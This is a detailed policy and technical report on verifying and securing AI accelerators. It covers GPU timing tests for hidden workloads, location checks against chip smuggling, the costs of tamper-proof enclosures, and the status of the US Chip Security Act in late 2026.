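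2. In repeated squaring, the GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by a large number N. The final answer is g^(2^T) mod N. Each step needs the previous result, so extra circuits can't shorten the calculation, but the GPU can run many such calculations side by side. It also produces a short proof, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the work.
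3. In the matrix test, the GPU multiplies large matrices on its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. To check whether C is really A times B, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. With the five rounds that the researchers used, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing, ignoring rounding errors. For the matrices in the experiment, the check takes about 2,200 times fewer multiplications than calculating C again.
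4. In the memory test, the verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable times for a hash that depends on those data. If the owner has moved some of them to the server's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch them over a slower connection.

The researchers ran the first two tests on an Nvidia T4, an older and much smaller data-centre GPU, and the other two on an H100. They repeated the tests while the GPU was running language models.

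| Test | GPU | Average time with no model running | Average time with a model running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s with TinyLlama; 51.6 s with Qwen 7B |
| Repeated squaring | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.0 s with Llama 2; 6.9 s with TinyLlama; 9.3 s with Qwen 7B |
| Matrix multiplication | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s with TinyLlama; 3.8 s with Qwen 7B; 4.7 s with Qwen 72B |

In the memory test, which used 60 gigabytes of random data, the answer took at least 0.35 seconds longer when the data were in the server's memory.

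Every model caused a delay in the three tests in the table, but the delay isn't a reliable guide to a model's size. Llama 2 used about 12 gigabytes of the T4's memory and slowed repeated squaring by 18%, while TinyLlama used only 2 gigabytes and slowed it by 34%. Monfared and colleagues attribute such differences to the circuits each model uses, since models that rely more on tensor cores leave more of the ordinary processing cores free for squaring.

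The hash search is also noisy because a GPU may find an answer on an early attempt or a very late one. Its solution times follow an exponential distribution, so their standard deviation is as large as their average. A verifier therefore has to add up the times from many puzzles. Suppose it uses 20 puzzles and sets the time limit so that an otherwise idle T4 exceeds it 5% of the time. At the measured averages, the test would detect Qwen 7B more than 99% of the time but TinyLlama only about 82%. A full round would take more than six minutes. Repeated squaring is far more consistent. In one set of 100 runs, the times averaged 5.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds.

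The matrix results need clarification before anyone uses them to set a limit. For the same matrix size and difficulty, the paper gives an average of 1.3 seconds in one experiment and 2.3 seconds in another. Both look too short, because the paper's description implies an average of 1,024 full matrix multiplications at that difficulty, which would take an H100 over a minute at its top 16-bit speed. The experiments probably used a different puzzle or definition of difficulty from the one described. The relative slowdowns may still be informative.

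### The cost of testing

The hash search, squaring and matrix tests ran continuously, so they raised the GPU's power use and slowed its legitimate work. Monfared and colleagues measured these effects over ten-minute periods with five models of different sizes. The memory test, which ran at random intervals within a two-minute window, barely changed power use or speed.

The method's drawback is the memory it occupies. The H100 in the experiment had 96 gigabytes, so the 60 gigabytes of random data left about 36 for everything else. Qwen 72B needed about 48 gigabytes and displaced some of the data, which the test detected. TinyLlama and Qwen 7B fitted in the free space. To detect smaller models this way, a verifier would have to fill more of the memory, leaving less for permitted work. The method therefore suits a chip that is supposed to be idle, or restricted to small models, better than one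 a lawful owner wants to use fully.

### Ways to cheat the timing tests

Monfared and colleagues call their measurements "heuristic indicators of usage, not … proofs". They don't set detection limits or estimate how often the tests would give false alarms or miss hidden work. Their experiments didn't include an owner trying to cheat.

If a verifier sent the first three kinds of puzzle only occasionally to save energy, a dishonest owner could pause the hidden model whenever a puzzle arrived and answer at normal speed. Continuous testing prevents this but ties up the GPU. The memory test is harder to cheat this way because pausing a model doesn't restore the missing data.

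An owner could also get another GPU to answer. The researchers propose identifying the GPU model from small rounding differences, but these can't distinguish one H100 from another. They accept outsourcing to an identical GPU in their threat model. If a verifier sent each chip a five-second puzzle every two minutes, one spare GPU could answer for up to 24 chips. The memory test would again be harder to evade, because a spare with 96 gigabytes of memory can hold only one chip's 60 gigabytes of data.

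The experiments ran already-trained models on one GPU at a time. They don't show whether the tests could distinguish training from ordinary use or detect a training run across thousands of chips. The tests would be most useful as an extra check on a chip owner's reports, and a suspicious result could prompt an inspection.

### Progress on the four projects

Petrie and Aarne divide flexHEG development into four projects, followed by work to combine them. The first project is a tamper-evident enclosure, where other industries and the funded companies have the most to offer. The roadmap's goal is a design that outside experts have attacked and data-centre staff can maintain. Bank security modules have met the first of these criteria, but on a much smaller scale.

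The second project is an open-source guarantee processor. Engineers could start from OpenTitan or an existing network card, but they would have to add the missing functions, manufacture the design and test it. The processor would need to store months of logs and either encrypt up to 800 gigabits a second or control a circuit that could.

The third missing piece is an accurate record of what the accelerators computed. Petrie and Aarne want a standard language for these records, and suggest starting on a programmable network card and leaving security until later. The timing study doesn't fill this gap, because its method can detect that a GPU is busy but not which operations it is performing.

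The fourth project is software that reads these records and checks whether a job followed the rules. Simple versions would count chips and operations, and later ones might detect reinforcement learning or confirm that a developer ran a safety test properly. Researchers can start with ordinary software logs before the guarantee processor exists, but a finished checker would still need accurate records from the third project.

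All four would then have to work together on typical AI jobs without much extra setup. Petrie and Aarne consider integration the main uncertainty. The 2027 deployment target is only weeks away, and the published work still covers only tests of separate parts.

### How ready is each part?

These ratings reflect published evidence, so unpublished work could be further along. "Deployed" means in regular use, "integrated prototype" means the main parts work together on an accelerator, and "laboratory demonstration" means someone has tested a part in isolation or on a stand-in.

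| Part | Readiness for AI accelerators | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation | Deployed to protect cloud customers | Resistance to an owner with physical access |
| Location check | Laboratory demonstration | Protection of the signing key; tests against deliberate delays |
| Offline licence | Concept, although Intel deployed a related system on server processors | A working version on an AI chip |
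| Embedded off-switch | Concept | Simulation and tests in silicon |
| Power meter | Laboratory demonstration | Published accuracy figures; an enclosure around the meter |
| Timing tests | Laboratory demonstration | Detection limits; tests against cheating |
| Tamper-sensing enclosure | Laboratory demonstration in computers; deployed for bank modules | Cooling, cables and repairs in an AI server |
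| Self-destruction | Laboratory demonstration | A connection to a sensor; reliability and safety |
| Guarantee processor and interlock | Concept | A version that can handle an accelerator's traffic |
| Enforced updates with k-of-n approval | Concept | A working version and an agreed group of approvers |
| Complete flexHEG system | Concept | Integration of all the parts |

The location check may be closer to deployment than its rating suggests. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, Nvidia seems to have already added an optional version to its chips. Longview described an initial prototype in 2025, but it relied on the server's CPU, which a hostile owner controls. Longview wanted later versions to sign the reply inside Nvidia's hardware.

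Nobody has yet shown a complete flexHEG system, so none has been independently tested against attackers. Outsiders have attacked some of the parts, including the trusted execution environments that researchers broke in 2025. The radio sensors and self-destruct mechanisms have so far been tested mainly by their developers.

Longview's call offered to pay for this missing work by funding dedicated teams to attack both new mechanisms and the security features already in chips such as the H100, especially secure boot. It also suggested contests, some open to anyone and others for vetted experts with more time and money. It was especially interested in flaws that a manufacturer can't patch after making the chip, since fixing those would have to wait for the next generation of hardware.

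## What hardening costs and what lawmakers ask for

No complete flexHEG system exists, so nobody knows what one would cost. Petrie and Aarne put the tolerable added cost at 1–2% of the cost of a data centre normally, 5% under regulation and 20% with high-level political support. For 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each, those percentages come to $30–60 million, $150 million and $600 million. The true allowances are larger because the data centre costs more than its accelerators, but each has to cover everything from the enclosure to lost working time.

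### What has a price and what doesn't

| Cost | Published figure | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area | About 0.5–1% of an H100 for embedded off-switches | The area of a finished guarantee processor |
| Power | None | The power use of a guarantee processor, interlock or enclosure |
| Speed and latency | Training 10–13% slower on eight B200s with confidential computing on | The delay an interlock would add |
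| Cooling | A calculated 42°C difference across a thick copper wall | Tests of a sealed accelerator under full load |
| Wrongly disabled chips | False alarms in 2.4% of one radio prototype's measurements | A yearly rate for any enclosure around an accelerator |
| Repair | None for sealed accelerators | Inspection costs and the number of spares needed |
| Engineering | $10 million to $100 million for a retrofit or firmware version | The cost of mass production |
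| Delay | 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated hardware | Manufacturers' own timetables |

Lost speed could easily be the largest of these costs. If encryption slowed training by 10%, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would need about 11,100 more to do the same work, at a cost of $333 million. At 13%, the cost would be about $450 million. Both are far above the $150 million that buyers might accept under regulation. The slowdown figures come from Nvidia's confidential computing, and an interlock with dedicated encryption circuits might slow training less.

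Some costs of hardening are hard to quantify. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why It’s So Difficult — And Costly — To Secure Chips* points out that security features make a design more complex, which can create new vulnerabilities. Because the best result of these features is that nothing happens, they are also hard to justify to a finance department.

### False triggers and ordinary failures

Suppose a tamper-responsive enclosure has a 0.1% chance each year of wrongly destroying its accelerator. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million. Over three years, the losses would total 0.3% of the fleet's price, which is within even the strictest tolerance.

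Showing that an enclosure was that reliable would be much harder. To be 95% confident that the false-trigger rate was below 0.1% a year, engineers would need about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false trigger, which could mean running 6,000 enclosures for six months. They could save money by putting heaters inside instead of accelerators. At one measurement a second, an enclosure that triggered on a single bad reading would have to limit false alarms to one in every 32 billion measurements. Requiring seven alarms in a row would bring the radio prototype's 2.4% false-alarm rate down to about that level if the errors were independent, but a fan that disturbs one reading will probably disturb the next.

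The yearly average also doesn't show the worst case. If the cooling failed in a hall of 10,000 accelerators and the temperature sensors falsely signaled an attack because of the heat, the enclosures could destroy $300 million of hardware in an afternoon.

Ordinary failures are a bigger problem than false triggers. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. At that rate, roughly 9% of the run's approximately 16,000 GPUs would have a fault each year, which is 90 times the false-trigger rate in the example. Newer GPUs may be more or less reliable.

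An operator who could never open the enclosures would have to seal spare GPUs inside them. If each of those faults permanently disabled a GPU, a rack would need about 24 spares to have 72 working GPUs after three years. That is a third more hardware, which exceeds even the 20% tolerance. Some of the faults probably needed only a restart, but if half were permanent, the rack would still need about 11 spares, or 15% more hardware.

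Letting technicians open the enclosures under supervision looks much cheaper. Suppose an inspector's time and a new seal cost $1,000 per repair. Even at the 9% rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 9,000 repairs a year. These would cost $9 million a year, which over three years comes to 0.9% of the fleet's price. But this arrangement is less secure, because technicians would open about 25 enclosures a day and any of those visits could be cover for tampering. It suits a tamper-evident enclosure better than one that destroys the chip when somebody opens it.

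### Engineers are cheaper than years

Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the four flexHEG projects total about 52 to 92 person-years, with no firm upper limit. At $300,000 per person-year, the labour would cost $16 million to $28 million, which is within the $10 million to $100 million they give for the whole effort. A team of 17 to 31 people could finish in three years. Even $100 million spread over a million accelerators is only $100 each, so money for engineers is not the main obstacle.

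Time is a harder constraint than money. Integrated hardware would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years, with 1 to 4 years for design and manufacturing and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones. Petrie and Aarne call the design and manufacturing estimate rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedule, though some sources say a major change takes three years. The displacement estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI's data on how quickly each generation of Nvidia chips displaced the last.

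If manufacturers began in January 2027, the new hardware would displace the old between late 2030 and late 2034.

The second estimate depends on how fast companies keep buying chips, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that slower growth would lengthen the wait. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, the chips in use today would make up an eighth of it after three years. With growth of only 40% a year, their share would take more than six years to fall that far.

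CNAS estimated in 2024 that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread deployment another four years, for a total of 5.5 to eight years. Ansari warns that the opportunity may last no longer than that, because chip manufacturing may become less concentrated before the hardware is ready.

### Location checks at the cheap end

Location verification needs no enclosure and, on recent chips, no new silicon. A trusted server, which researchers call a landmark, times the chip's signed reply. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore and the nearest forbidden data centre is 2,000 kilometres from the landmark. A signal would take at least 13.3 milliseconds to travel there and back, so a quicker reply proves that the chip is not in a forbidden data centre.

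Busy networks and slow software can only add to the measured time, so they can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. To reduce this error, the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. Forwarding the messages through a computer in Singapore doesn't help a smuggler, because that computer can't sign the number and has to wait for the distant chip to do it.

Landmarks have to be fairly close to the chips they check. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal between a landmark and a compliant chip 1,400 kilometres away would need at least 14 milliseconds for the round trip, and the chip would fail the test.

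*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates therefore can't describe the same network. Transformer adds that a demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, which suggests that regulators might not have to build many of their own.

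Both figures are far below the cost of hardening. If a million exported chips shared the network, the more expensive version would cost $12.50 per chip per year.

### Copied keys and silent chips

A copied device key defeats the timing test, because the test locates whatever holds the key. A smuggler would have to extract each chip's key separately, but one small computer beside the landmark could then respond to the test on behalf of thousands of chips.

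*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying GPUs by their physical characteristics, so that a stolen key would no longer be enough to impersonate one. Such a fingerprint would have to distinguish one H100 from another, and the rounding differences in the timing study by Monfared and colleagues could not do that.

Most smugglers don't need to extract anything. According to Transformer, a shell company or distributor typically imports the GPUs legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that timed replies reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A diverted chip may never reply to a landmark. An owner can also unplug a chip after it passes one check and move it before the next.

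In both cases the chip doesn't reply to the regulator, but neither does a broken chip. Suppose 4,500 chips in a fleet of 100,000 fail in a year and smugglers divert another 1,000. If inspectors asked owners to produce chips chosen at random from the whole fleet, 1% of the requests would be for smuggled chips. If they asked only for the 5,500 chips that didn't reply, 18% would be. The location check therefore makes each inspection about 18 times as likely to involve a smuggled chip, although it doesn't stop the smuggling.

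### What CSET found

The most detailed assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It concludes that governments could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that doing so would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also says that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

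The researchers judged five kinds of method by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, co-author Jacob Feldgoise says that only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software were not secure enough. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

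That is strong evidence about which method to try first, but a cheaper way to find smuggled chips may still miss most of them. Feldgoise says no one can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. According to one estimate cited with the interview, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

CSET estimates that timed replies can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Location also does not show who is using the chip. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. US regulators have begun to address remote use separately. Rules from November 2026 require companies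 to get a licence before exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

CSET proposes that one organisation track where every chip should be, even after resale, and that an independent third party run the servers. That way, a chip maker would not have to report on its own customers. The regulator, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would at first let companies choose their own methods and could mandate the best ones after a trial period.

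### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require some form of this checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. In July 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers were moving to add three China-focused export measures, including the Act, to the annual defence bill.

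The last important holdout was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. The Act isn't law yet because Congress still has to pass the final bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

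The Chip Security Act would require modest security. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips outside the United States. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the listed options include timed replies and periodic on-site audits. It would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible when the Act became law.

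That last condition rules out most of the hardware in the flexHEG proposals. Commerce couldn't demand a tamper-responsive enclosure for accelerators if nobody had built one by the date of enactment. The quoted text also sets no standard for resisting physical attack, so a company might comply by having auditors count its chips.

The Act also doesn't require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill. This addresses part of Nvidia's 2025 objection, but it also means that a smuggled chip would keep working after the regulator noticed it was missing. The Senate's original version would at least have required exporters to report credible evidence of tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

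Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that the text calls the audits "periodic", which doesn't mean random. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones, and statistical sampling doesn't help if the owner can prepare the sample. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring short-notice visits.

### "Potentially infeasible"

The chip industry fought the bill from the start. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups asked Congress to hold off on the bill until experts had reviewed its technical feasibility. In March 2026, the SIA called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

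Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill and has designed computer chips, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, and described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

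Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself because he wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's products are better evidence. *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (TRT World, December 2025) reported that the company had privately demonstrated a location feature as an optional software update. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

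Fleet Intelligence is free software that runs on the customer's servers. It collects data on each GPU's use, power, temperature and faults, and attests that the GPU is running approved firmware, as Converge Digest explains. It combines server data with communication delays to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has published the code for the part that runs on the servers, so customers can check what it collects.

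On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. It has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News reports that the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but many of the chips already abroad are older.

After this announcement, "infeasible" is hard to defend. The bill offers several methods and requires only what is practicable, so companies that couldn't use timed replies could still use audits. "Untested" is more accurate, because Fleet Intelligence has run mainly for customers who chose to install it, and no one has published a test of it against an owner who wanted to deceive it. Neoclouds that hope to buy more GPUs have a good reason to cooperate, unlike a shell company that plans to disappear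 after one shipment.

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. His original plan, which Reuters reported in 2025, would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to introduce a bill next year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. That would make smuggled chips less useful, but it would also give their owners a much stronger reason to attack them. A smuggler can ignore a location check by not letting the chip respond, but would have to break a licence check to use the chip at all. A licence check therefore needs better protection than anything the Act requires.

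### How much hardening for which use?

| Use | Reasonable minimum | Main cost | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding smuggled chips | Timed, signed replies, followed by inspections of silent chips | Inspectors; the servers may cost a few million dollars a year | Now, for recent GPUs |
| Reports from domestic AI companies | Secure boot, attestation and random audits | Software and auditors | Now for firmware reports; later for reliable records of computing |
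| Licences for exported chips | A firmware licence check with rollback protection, and better-protected keys in later chips | Support for lawful users, and repeated fixes as attackers find flaws | Perhaps six months for a first version |
| Verifying a treaty | Tamper-evident trays or racks with random inspections | Supervised repairs, possibly lost speed | Two to four years if retrofitting goes smoothly |
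| Enforcing a treaty after a state leaves | A guarantee processor built into the accelerator and an enclosure that disables the chip | Spares, false triggers and lost speed | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

Expensive enclosures would add little for the first two uses. Investigators looking for smuggling rings can tolerate some false replies, and a domestic regulator can send auditors and rely on whistleblowers. BIS also has a limited budget. Avellar reports that the Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole agency for fiscal year 2027, and that even this wouldn't close its resource gap.

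A firmware license check would be cheap and quick to add, but one software flaw could let users bypass it on every chip that used it. It makes sense as a way to raise smugglers' costs while the hardware improves, provided nobody relies on it to stop a state adversary.

Treaty verification justifies paying for enclosures, because inspectors can replace seals and supervise repairs. Of the five uses, only enforcement against a state that has left the treaty probably can't rely on retrofitting, and it also has the longest lead time. A government that wanted this option by the early 2030s would have to persuade manufacturers to start the design work in 2027, before anyone had negotiated the treaty.
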